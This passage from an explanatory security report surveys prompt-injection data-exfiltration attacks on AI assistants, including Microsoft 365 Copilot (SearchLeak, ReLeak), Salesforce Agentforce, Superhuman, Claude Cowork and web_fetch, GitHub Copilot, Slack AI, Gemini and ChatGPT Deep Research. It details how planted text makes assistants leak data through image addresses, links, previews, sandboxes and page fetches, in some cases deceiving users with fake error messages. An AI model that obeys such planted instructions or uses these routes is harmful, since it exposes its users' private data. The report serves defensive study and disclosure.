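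Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" on its own scale but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual standard. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft counted the victim's click as a required action, while the database assessed the flaw as needing no action from her. The two assessments were otherwise the same. CVSS adds a figure for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw to a figure for the harm. The figure for ease includes a factor of 0.62 if the victim must act and 0.85 if she need not, which makes it 2.84 or 3.89 here. Adding 3.60 for the harm and rounding up to one decimal place gives 6.5 or 7.5.

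The Next Web reports that both bodies gave 6.5. However, the change log in CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the database added its own assessment on 8 June. Varonis published details of the attack a week later, so the database's analysts may not have known how it worked. Microsoft's score fits those details better, although needing a click on a genuine Microsoft link is only a small obstacle to an attacker.

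SearchLeak was one of several attacks on Copilot that began with a link. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes an earlier one, Varonis's Reprompt, which targeted the consumer version of Copilot and kept running after the victim closed the chat. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, which Varonis published in August 2026. It combined malicious links with lasting false entries in Copilot's memory, and Microsoft patched it too.

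### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered by the team that found EchoLeak. Each begins as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves when the user asks it an ordinary question. The user does not have to open the email, click on anything or approve any permission (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks.

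Microsoft added another input filter in early July 2026, a few weeks before Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws on 29 July. Microsoft's email security service, Defender for Office 365, began checking for messages written to manipulate AI assistants and quarantining those it classified with the highest confidence (Microsoft, 2026). The filter is on by default, but only for customers on certain plans. It is unclear whether it would have caught Cato's emails.

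The three attacks differ in how the data gets out. In one, Copilot puts the data in the address of an image, the user's browser loads the image through Bing, and Bing passes the data to the attacker's server. In another, Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and the data leaves the company when Microsoft's background software later processes the file. In the third, Copilot writes and runs a small program in a sandbox that should have no network access. The researchers got around that restriction, and the program sent the data directly to an outside server. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the documentation described this traffic as blocked.

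Faisal gives the following identifiers and dates. AIAIAI.FYI, which relies on the news site BleepingComputer, gives the same dates. Two of the three identifiers did not yet have a full public record when Faisal wrote.

| Exit | Identifier | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |
| Saved files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Images through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |

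Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and fixed it within about seven weeks. Cato had reported all three flaws by 20 August, so the Bing route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knows of no real attack that used any of the three flaws.

The Bing flaw is the most awkward for Microsoft because the company had fixed SearchLeak by 4 June, at least 55 days before Cato reported its own Bing attack. Microsoft's fix still left some way of sending a request through Bing to an outside server. The two attacks may have used different functions of Bing, but a defence against the general class of attack would have covered both. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made."

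### New features as new exits

Faisal argues that ReLeak happened because Copilot kept gaining abilities, such as showing images, writing files and running code, and each became a new way for data to leave. This fits two of the ReLeak attacks. It doesn't fit the Bing attack, because Copilot could already show images in 2025 and Bing was already an approved source. It also doesn't fit SearchLeak, which used a new way in but sent data out through an existing route.

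The two newer exits also have different causes. Microsoft knew that a program with network access could send data out, so it tried to cut the sandbox off, but the barrier had a gap. Saving a file doesn't send data to anyone, and the file became an exit only because other Microsoft software later processed it and connected to the outside. To foresee this, the designers of the file feature would have needed to know about every program that might open a file and what each one does with the links inside.

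The same thing had happened with images. Neither Teams nor Bing was built to serve Copilot's answers, and both fetched outside addresses for their own purposes. Apart from EchoLeak's early one-click version and the sandbox, every route in these three disclosures ended with a Microsoft server making a request that the limits on Copilot did not cover. A large company has many such servers, and connecting an assistant to one more product can open a route even if the assistant gains no new ability. Email may become another route, since Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can write messages. There is also a separate dispute over one-click links in Copilot Chat.

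### How the output limits failed

Copilot's input filters and output limits both failed in EchoLeak and in all the ReLeak attacks, but this doesn't mean they are equally unreliable. A leak succeeds only when every defence on its path fails, so reports of successful leaks will always show both failing. Blocked attacks, such as an email whose image the browser refused to load, go unreported. The reports are therefore better evidence of how each defence fails and how to repair it than of which is more reliable.

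EchoLeak's email got through because the classifier misclassified its text. Microsoft can train the classifier on that email, but an attacker can write a different one. The output limits failed because of flaws that engineers can find and fix: redaction code that missed a way of writing links, a safeguard that ran too late, approved servers that forwarded requests, and a sandbox with a gap. Once Microsoft fixes one of these flaws, the attack that relied on it stops working whatever the model writes, so in that sense Microsoft's deterministic measures work as it says they do.

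The output limits also made the attacks harder even before anyone fixed their flaws. Aim's researchers would have had a zero-click attack as soon as they got an image past redaction, but because of the content security policy, they also had to find a Microsoft service that would forward the request. The first one they found needed the victim's cooperation.

Microsoft has not shown that it can fix this whole class of flaws as well as individual cases. A list of approved domains is only as safe as the least careful service on it, and Microsoft's list included large products with many functions. OpenAI's public-address rule avoids this weakness, because an address that runs through Bing and contains the estimator's bid would not be in the index. But Microsoft could not simply copy the rule, because Copilot has to show pictures from a company's own SharePoint sites, and a public crawler should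 never have seen those addresses. The rule also would not have helped with the code sandbox, and would have helped with saved files only if the background software applied it too.

Microsoft reserves user approval for cases where blocking is not enough. In these attacks, Copilot showed the images, saved the files and ran the code without asking for approval. Having to approve each action would be tiresome, since people use Copilot to do these things many times a day.

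The remaining defence is to restrict what Copilot can read. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, but a company that kept its most sensitive files away from Copilot would have had less data at risk. Varonis gave similar advice after SearchLeak, recommending that companies let Copilot index less. This works against every route out, including those nobody has found yet. The drawback is that the estimator could no longer ask Copilot about her costing sheet.

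## Lists of approved sites at Salesforce, Superhuman and Anthropic

Microsoft's list of approved image sources let data out because it included Teams and Bing, which both passed requests on to other servers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers reported leaks through approved destinations at three more companies. In each case the software enforced the list correctly, but one of the entries was unsafe.

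### An expired domain at Salesforce

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of their customers. Its assistant, Agentforce, answers employees' questions from those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a record of a possible customer, or lead. Anyone can therefore put text where Agentforce will read it.

The security company Noma used such a form in an attack it named ForcedLeak. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead, the assistant also followed the instructions the visitor had planted. It collected data about other leads and put it in the address of an image (The Hacker News, 2025).

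Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from loading that image. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report, shows that the policy listed 22 domains, 15 of them with a wildcard, a symbol that approves every site under a domain. Salesforce had let the registration of one of the 22 lapse. Noma's researchers bought it for $5, and the browser then sent the data to their server because the policy still approved the domain. Noma considers this the critical step, since the data could not have left without it.

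Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain, and Willison (2025) writes in *ForcedLeak* that the company audited and corrected the policy before adding a new control. An audit like this needs repeating because the policy depends on domain registrations, which expire unless renewed. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that people should expect more such flaws, partly because developers understand their systems' dependencies poorly.

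### Trusted URLs

The new control, Trusted URLs, took effect on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report. An administrator must now approve any outside address before an agent can write or call it, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the web app replaces every unapproved link or image address with a placeholder before it displays a reply in the Agentforce chat window.

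Salesforce applies this output limit by default and describes it as protection "after a successful prompt injection", so it doesn't depend on stopping the injection. Salesforce also offers an input filter that detects planted instructions, but only as an optional test feature, and PromptArmor says Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who switch it on.

Redaction can break ordinary work. TechNadu reports that agents might stop working until an administrator adds the domains they need, for example if they link to feedback forms or another company's documentation, or show images from outside sites. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, administrators must enter each outside data source by hand before the assistant can finish importing its data, which becomes tedious as the number of sources grows.

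Administrators may be tempted to approve too much. They can also use wildcards, and each entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, not only to its agents. PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where the public can post material. It also recommends approving a domain for images only if replies are meant to show images from it. If a domain is approved only for links, an attacker who finds a weakness in it still needs a user to click. Salesforce lets administrators set these limits for each entry, but warns in its documentation that not every browser enforces them.

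With Trusted URLs, customers also have to keep track of whether the domains they approved have expired, which Salesforce itself had failed to do. If the owner of an approved domain lets it expire, the feature will still not redact addresses on that domain.

Salesforce also has a data masking setting, which replaces details such as names, email addresses and card numbers with placeholders before the text reaches the model. Masking has the same benefit and drawback as keeping sensitive files away from Copilot.

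### A shared Google domain at Superhuman

Superhuman makes an email program with a built-in assistant. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a user asked the assistant to summarise her recent mail, which included a malicious email she had not opened. The assistant put the contents of other emails in an image address, and her browser sent them out when it displayed the summary. One reply leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

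Superhuman's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but approved a Google domain. That domain also hosted a service that lets account holders collect and read data sent by other people, and the attacker had set up one of these collections.

Google still owned the domain, and its service worked as intended. Superhuman presumably had a good reason to approve the domain, but approving a domain covers everything its owner runs there. PromptArmor found a plainer mistake in Google's programming tool, Antigravity, whose default list of approved sites for its browser included one where anyone can log incoming requests.

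PromptArmor told Superhuman about the email leak on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first repair on Tuesday. It released further repairs until 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published. Switching a feature off is the crudest way to limit its output, but it protected users while Superhuman repaired the flaw.

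The researchers also found parts of Superhuman's products that didn't restrict requests to a list of approved sites. Superhuman Go, a newer assistant, loaded an image from the researchers' own domain. The email assistant's web search could open any address, so an attacker could have ignored the image policy.

### Anthropic's own file service

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork reads folders on the user's computer and runs programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one. By default, those programs can contact only destinations on an approved list, which is meant to stop a misled agent from sending files elsewhere.

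Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a confidential file could be sent to an attacker despite the list of approved sites. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the list included Anthropic's own service for developers, which accepted the victim's file into the attacker's account.

This entry would have passed every check suggested by the other two cases. Anthropic owned the domain, and the service did not publish the file or send it to another company. It put the file in a private account, but the wrong one. The list controlled which server a program could contact, but not whose files went into whose account.

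Cowork did not ask the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor extracted customer records the same way from Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting planted instructions. Better training may make such attacks fail more often, but here it did not stop data from leaving through the gap in the list.

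The flaw was older than Cowork. Rehberger had described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* after Anthropic gave Claude's tool for running code network access. He reported it on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. OpenAI had given him much the same answer about ChatGPT's memory in 2024. After he published his findings on Claude, Anthropic told him the flaw was in scope, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

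When PromptArmor published its findings in January, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. This would reduce the data an attacker could steal through the agent. Anthropic also advised people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, thought it unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to recognise such actions. Keeping sensitive files away is also an odd precaution for a product that people are supposed to use on their own files.

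### GitHub switches images off

GitHub stores programmers' source code, and its assistant, GitHub Copilot Chat, answers questions about that code, including code in private projects. GitHub has twice had to deal with leaks through images.

Rehberger reported a leak in the version for the code editor Visual Studio Code in February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix that June. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes the fix as blocking images from untrusted domains, but Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* says the assistant no longer seemed to show images at all. A summary in Vulners' *Source Code and data exfiltration via Github Copilot*, which may concern a different report, agrees with Willison and adds that GitHub introduced warnings about links.

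The next leak was on GitHub's website, whose strict policy let browsers load images only from domains that GitHub owned. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, still extracted private code and an unpublished security flaw. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* traces the leak to Camo, a GitHub server that fetches pictures from other websites for programmers to use in their project pages.

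GitHub had foreseen that someone might use Camo to carry data, so Camo fetches an image only if GitHub has cryptographically signed its address. A misled assistant can't forge that signature, so Copilot couldn't write a new address with a secret in it. But Mayraz could get GitHub to sign addresses in advance, and Copilot then leaked data through which of them it chose. The estimator's case involved the same kind of leak, through a choice among fixed replies, but here one reply could include many images.

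Signatures work well for a page whose author chooses the images before anyone else reads it. Copilot writes its reply after reading the user's private code, so even its choice of images can depend on that code.

GitHub fixed the leak on 14 August 2025. Legit Security, which discovered it, says GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports a narrower fix, in which GitHub told Mayraz it had disallowed the use of Camo to leak sensitive information. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports both measures. The accounts are compatible, since a chat that displays no images makes no requests to Camo, and Legit Security's is probably right.

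GitHub lost little by giving up images, because programmers asking about code can mostly do without them. An assistant that explains charts or finds photographs would lose more. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, lets customers decide in Copilot Studio, its product for building assistants. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes settings that turn off images and clickable links.

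### Checking the entries on a list

Before approving a destination, an operator needs to know that the expected party still owns it, that it doesn't store data where a stranger can read it, and that it doesn't forward requests. If the destination has accounts, it must also keep a misled assistant from putting one customer's data in another customer's account.

Ownership is the easiest to verify. A program can look up when each domain's registration expires and send an alert, and a company can renew its own domains years ahead. Salesforce could have prevented ForcedLeak this way for a few dollars. Wildcards complicate the check because different parties may run the sites under one domain.

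Storage is harder to check. Suppose the estimator's firm wants its assistant to show pictures from a supplier's online catalogue. The firm has to find out who can read the site's request logs, and whether the site has forms, comments or uploads that would show an outsider what was sent. It can look for these features and ask the supplier about them. But the supplier might add a customer forum next month without telling anyone, which would make a previously safe entry on the list unsafe.

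Forwarding has the same problem, and testers can find only the forwarding functions they think to try. Owning the service helps less than one might expect, as the Teams, Bing and Camo cases showed.

An operator can test whether the assistant can leak data to another account on an approved service by trying to send one test customer's file to another's account. A company that runs both the assistant and the service, as Anthropic does, can also make the service reject uploads from the assistant's virtual machine unless they go to the user's own account. For another company's service, the operator would need software that inspects each request, because a list of approved domains can't distinguish between accounts.

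A company has a reasonable chance of meeting all these conditions if its list contains a few servers that it runs itself and that only serve images. The Google domain on Superhuman's list didn't fit that description, and neither do most sites people want an assistant to use. OpenAI's public-address rule avoids much of this work.

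## Links in Slack AI, Copilot and Gemini answers

GitHub lost little by turning off images in its coding assistant. Links are harder to give up because people use them to open the documents an answer refers to. They also seem safer than images because they normally need a click. Vendors and researchers disagree about how much protection the click provides, and some chat applications request a link's address before anyone clicks it.

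### Slack AI

Slack is a workplace messaging service that sorts conversations into channels. Everyone in a company's workspace can read a public channel, but only members of a private channel can read it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* explained in August 2024 that Slack AI answered a user's questions by searching her private channels and every public channel, including those she had never joined.

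An attacker with an account in the workspace could therefore create a public channel, stay its only member, and plant instructions there. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer had stored an API key (a secret code that lets a program use an online service) in a private channel that only she could read. When she asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the key and the attacker's instructions. It answered with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link contained the key in its address, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker's server. The attacker did not need access to the private channel or knowledge of what was in it.

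Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributes to an answer, but users could not rely on it to do so. Here it cited only the developer's own channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In another test, where the link led to a phishing page and carried no data, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which all members of a workspace can search, and that this was "intended behavior". This reply does not address the case PromptArmor published, in which only the planted message was public and the key was private.

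PromptArmor disclosed the problem publicly on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that in very limited circumstances someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain in its statement what the patch changed, so it is unclear whether it restricted the links, the search or something else.

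Not having an account was also becoming less of an obstacle. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents as well as messages. An outsider might then be able to plant text in a document and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor thought this was highly likely to work but had finished its tests before the change. It advised administrators to use Slack's settings to keep files out of Slack AI's answers for the time being.

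### Link previews

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's server fetches the page to show a title and picture under the message, which programmers call unfurling. The fetch sends the whole address to the site's owner, just as a click would. A link that would need a click to leak data in an assistant's own window can therefore leak it without one when the assistant posts the link in a chat application.

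Rehberger warned about this in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do*, published on Embrace The Red. In a short comment on the warning, under the same title, Willison (2024) wrote that he "hadn't thought about" this route before, although he had been collecting such cases for more than a year.

Slack fetches links by default to preview them, including links that apps post. Developers can turn previews off by disabling two options in each message their app sends, one for links and one for media. Users then lose the title and thumbnail but can still read and click the link, which is a smaller loss than most output limits cause. However, every developer has to know about the options.

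Anthropic left link previews on in a connector it published to let assistants post to Slack. Slack's server contacted outside sites to preview links even when an administrator had restricted the connector to a single private channel. A company might reasonably let the assistant post to such a channel without approval, since only colleagues would see the messages. In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, Rehberger records that he reported the flaw on 27 May 2025 and that Anthropic archived the connector two days later, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Anthropic does not plan to patch it. People were still downloading the connector more than 14,000 times a week, so Rehberger published the advisory to tell them to turn previews off themselves. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger rated it 7.5.

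The same problem appeared in 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that people often use through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw's default Telegram setup left users exposed, and that one line in its configuration file turns link previews off. Apostol, in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, also lists Discord and Microsoft Teams as affected.

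PromptArmor recommends that messaging companies let developers control link previews, ideally for each chat separately, and that agent developers use that control or pass it on to the user. Neither group can prevent the leak alone. A developer might test an assistant on a web page, find that its links need a click, and wrongly assume the same is true in Telegram, where a preview can request the link without one. A content security policy wouldn't help, because the messaging company's server makes the request.

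### What Google and Microsoft told Checkmarx

Google treats images and links differently in Gemini. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a sanitiser (software that cleans up an answer before the user sees it) blocks any image from an outside address. Google says a leak like EchoLeak's therefore does not apply to Gemini. For links, it relies on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. If Gemini summarises an email containing a link that Safe Browsing flags as unsafe, the summary shows "suspicious link removed" instead of the link.

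*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) counts this cleaning of addresses among Google's deterministic defences. One advantage, according to Gavish, is that Google can respond quickly to a new attack by changing a setting, without waiting to retrain a model. But while the image rule blocks every outside address, the link rule blocks only those that Google has reason to suspect. Even if software applies a list of bad sites perfectly, it can still let a bad site through because nobody has listed it.

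The security company Checkmarx made this objection after reporting a one-click leak in Gemini on 5 October 2025. Google closed the report four days later with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" but did not say what would have been infeasible. Its reply, which Checkmarx reproduces in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, gave a different reason, that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google added that its bounty programme covers only flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data".

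Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* suggest a reason. They distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from "abuse risks", which are often inherent in a useful feature. Google says it often shouldn't disable such a feature but should add protections against large-scale misuse. Links fit that description. Google had put an earlier leak through a Gemini link in this category, which could reveal a user's location and the facts Gemini had saved about her. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) records that Google rolled back the model and paid a bounty. So Google does sometimes act on a leak that needs a click, and in its reply to Checkmarx it doesn't explain why the leak they reported fell below the threshold.

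On 15 October, Checkmarx reported to Microsoft a leak from Copilot Chat that needed no click. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability because the leak required several actions that users don't take by default, did not reproduce reliably, and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. It passed the finding to its engineers to look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

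Checkmarx concluded that Microsoft would not fix a one-click version either. That may be right, but Microsoft didn't mention links in its reply, and its published policy doesn't exclude leaks that need a click. On Microsoft's scale for flaws in AI systems, data theft is "Critical" if it needs no user interaction and "Important", the next grade down, if it needs "one or more clicks". Microsoft treats the scale as a guideline, and it rated SearchLeak critical even though the victim had to click.

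Microsoft has also fixed a leak that required the user to click. The researcher Adam Logue got Microsoft 365 Copilot to draw a diagram containing a fake login button, which sent recent emails to an outside server when the user pressed it. According to daily.dev, Microsoft responded by removing the interactive parts of such diagrams. Logue received no bounty because Copilot was outside the scope of the bounty programme at the time.

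Checkmarx accepts Google's answer as a legitimate one, but argues that if vendors leave this risk to users, they should warn them about it.

### Whether a click is consent

SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bounty programme covers attacks that leak sensitive information "without user approval". If clicking a link counts as approval, a leak that requires a click might not qualify.

There is a case for counting the click as a safeguard, since it gives the victim a chance to stop the leak and some people won't click. Employees already have to judge the links in their email, and Checkmarx concedes that this danger is not unique to AI.

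But a person who clicks a link agrees only to open a page. Microsoft sets a stricter standard when it relies on the user, asking for "explicit consent" to "a specific action", such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted. The developer in the Slack AI case thought she was logging in and did not know she was sending anything, so she can hardly have agreed to send her key.

A link with private data in its address also gives the attacker an advantage over ordinary email phishing. Someone who opens a phishing page can still notice that it looks wrong and close it before typing a password, but with this kind of link the browser sends the data before the page appears.

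The remaining protection is what the user can see before clicking. In Slack AI, hovering over the link showed the attacker's address with the key in it, so a careful developer could have caught the theft. But she would have had to distrust her company's own assistant enough to check, and phones have no pointer to hover with. Checking also doesn't always work, because the stolen data in a link can be invisible to the user, as it was in a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak that Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*.

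Software can show a warning after a user clicks a link and before the page opens. Google's programming notebook, Colab, did this for outside links, but Embrace The Red found that it skipped the warning for Google's own domains. The same kind of blanket trust later let data out at Superhuman. OpenAI's warning for unverified links is more useful because it tells users that opening the page may share data from their conversation, so anyone who reads it and continues has at least accepted that risk.

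Microsoft counted its warnings as a reason not to treat Checkmarx's finding as a vulnerability, but gave no figures on how many users heed them. Without such evidence, a click on an ordinary link is better treated as an obstacle that lowers an attacker's success rate than as permission. The obstacle is also less effective in larger companies, where more people may see the link. If 50 employees each saw a planted link and each had an independent 5% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click would be about 92%.

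### Links as citations

An assistant that displayed no outside links would avoid the problem, but its readers would lose the citations they use to check its answers. Suppose the estimator's assistant tells her that the price of steel has risen 6% since she wrote her costing sheet. If it links to the supplier's price notice, she can check the figure there. Without the link, she has to search for the notice or trust the assistant. Planted text can also make an assistant give false figures, and removing links would make that attack harder to catch.

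How much less useful an assistant becomes without links depends on what it is for. Slack AI answered mostly from material inside Slack, so it could have kept its links to messages and dropped nearly all others without much harm. Removing links would do more harm to a web search assistant, which needs to cite outside sites.

A designer can keep many of these citations without letting the model write addresses. The software has a record of every page and message the search returned. If the model marks its sources only by number, the software can attach each address from that record, so the model cannot add the bid to an address. The model could still reveal a little by choosing which sources to cite. Users would lose links to pages outside the search results, including links the model composed for them, such as a map search with their destination filled in.

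Slack AI could use the same record to make up for the missing citation, by listing every message the software had given the model, cited or not. The list would be long, because a search retrieves many messages that the answer never uses, and most people would probably ignore it. But the developer who asked for her key could have seen a public channel she had never heard of listed next to her own private one.

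## Web fetching by Claude, ChatGPT Deep Research and Atlassian Rovo

A link in an answer leaks data only when a person or a preview service opens it. Many assistants can also open web pages themselves, usually to find facts newer than their training data. Every request sends an address to the server's owner, so a tool that only reads pages can still leak data.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, warns customers who have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data that the owner of a fetched website may still keep whatever the address contained. An assistant that must ask before sending an email, but not before opening a page, can therefore still send data out without asking.

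### Browser requests and server requests

In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the victim's browser leaked the data by requesting an image. The request crossed her employer's network, where security software could log or block it. When Claude or ChatGPT fetches a page, the request usually starts on the vendor's servers, so the employer's network carries only her conversation with the assistant.

Radware, which sells network security, points out in *ShadowLeak* that an employer's web gateway, monitoring of staff computers and browser policies cannot detect such a request. Nothing needs to appear on the user's screen either. Customers could see just as little of what happened in Copilot's code sandbox, from which data reached an outside server in one of the ReLeak attacks. Customers therefore depend on the vendor's rules and on whatever settings the vendor provides.

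### Claude's rule about addresses

Anthropic released a tool for developers called web_fetch in September 2025. Claude may not use it to fetch an address that Claude has composed. Software outside the model enforces this rule by accepting only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. These could come from the user's messages, search results, pages Claude had already fetched, or the results of other tools run by the developer's software.

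When Willison read about the tool, he had hoped for a stricter rule that accepted only addresses supplied by the user. He noticed that even this rule could fail, because developers often paste untrusted text into what the software treats as the user's message. Still, he thought the ban on addresses composed by the model gave the most protection, since most thefts had worked by getting the model to write private data into an address. He tried the tool in the ordinary Claude app, found the same limits, and concluded that an attacker could not use it to take data out.

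Ten months later, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that an attacker could. Ayush Paul, a security researcher, also tested the ordinary app. He had not connected a mailbox or any files, but Claude's memory gives it a summary of the user's recent conversations at the start of each new one and lets it search older ones.

Paul first asked Claude to open an address containing his name on his own server. The tool refused, as Anthropic intended. He then found that the tool would open any link on a page it had already fetched, which is how Claude moved around a website. A site's owner chooses its links and can see which ones a visitor follows. While the conversation on Paul's screen looked normal, Claude passed his name, employer and home city to his server by choosing among his links, without composing any addresses itself.

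Claude's training made the attack somewhat harder. Paul's simpler instructions worked unreliably or made Claude suspicious, and he had to try several approaches before he found one that it followed. Once he had, only the address rule could still stop the data from leaking.

Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself, according to Willison (2026). It then removed the exception. The French technology site Numerama also reported the fix on 16 July, in *Les gens leur confient tout* by Baba Aissa (2026).

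| Where the address comes from | September 2025 rule | After the July 2026 fix |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own message | Allowed | Allowed |
| Results of Claude's web search | Allowed | Allowed |
| A link on a page Claude has fetched | Allowed | Blocked |
| Claude's own composition | Blocked | Blocked |

The fix means Claude can no longer browse from page to page. Suppose the estimator gives Claude the address of a steel supplier's website and asks for the current prices, which are in a document linked from the home page. Claude used to be able to follow the link, but now it can open the document only if a web search returns it or she finds the address and pastes it in. The same limit applies to the next page of a long report or a source cited in an article. People who use Claude for research will probably notice the change, though those who ask quick factual questions may never do so.

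It is unclear whether Anthropic made the same change for developers. Its developer guide had also listed fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses. In the guide, Anthropic warned of a "residual risk" and suggested turning the tool off, restricting it to an allowlist of domains, or capping the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default.

A cap on fetches limits how much can leak but may not protect a short secret. If each fetch is a choice among ten addresses, five fetches can convey at most 5 × log₂ 10, or about 17 bits. Identifying the estimator's bid among 1,000 possible figures takes only about ten bits. An allowlist gives stronger protection if the developer can find domains that are safe to approve. Anthropic warns that some letters from other alphabets look identical to English ones, so a domain on the list may not be the one it appears to be.

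### ShadowLeak and its sequel

The same weakness had already appeared in OpenAI's Deep Research, which spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and files before it writes a report and can be connected to a user's Gmail account. In the ShadowLeak attack, Radware's researchers sent a user an email with planted instructions. When the user asked for research on that day's mail, Deep Research read the email, took an employee's name and address from another message, and requested a URL containing them. The user did not have to open the email or click anything.

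OpenAI was already checking image addresses with url_safe, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open. The model's refusals were the main obstacle to the attack. It identified the first versions of the email as malicious, and when later versions directed it to a suspicious address, it searched for the address instead of opening it. But the refusals were inconsistent, and Radware revised the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

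Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published the attack on 18 September. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, a spokesperson said Radware had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. The same researchers say the leak leaves no evidence on customers' networks, so this is weak reassurance, and OpenAI is better placed to know whether anyone has used it.

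Radware, which was developing a product to protect AI agents, recommended removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them. But it thought it would work better to monitor whether the agent's actions still match what the user asked for. OpenAI instead limited the output. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could now open only web addresses it had received, without changing them. Radware doesn't say whether software enforced this or OpenAI had trained the model to comply.

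This was similar to Anthropic's rule and failed in the same way. The attacker's email contained a set of complete URLs, and ChatGPT leaked private data through which ones it opened. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's public report to 8 January 2026, six months before Paul's. Anthropic's exception was still in place during those six months, although anyone responsible for web_fetch could have read the report and asked whether Claude had the same problem. Anthropic may have been doing so when Paul wrote in, since it said it had already found the flaw.

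Both companies had relied on whether an address appeared in the conversation, as OpenAI's early image check apparently did, but an attacker can put addresses there. After ZombieAgent, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they were in a well-known public index, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. OpenAI went on to announce this public-address rule in January.

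### Atlassian Rovo

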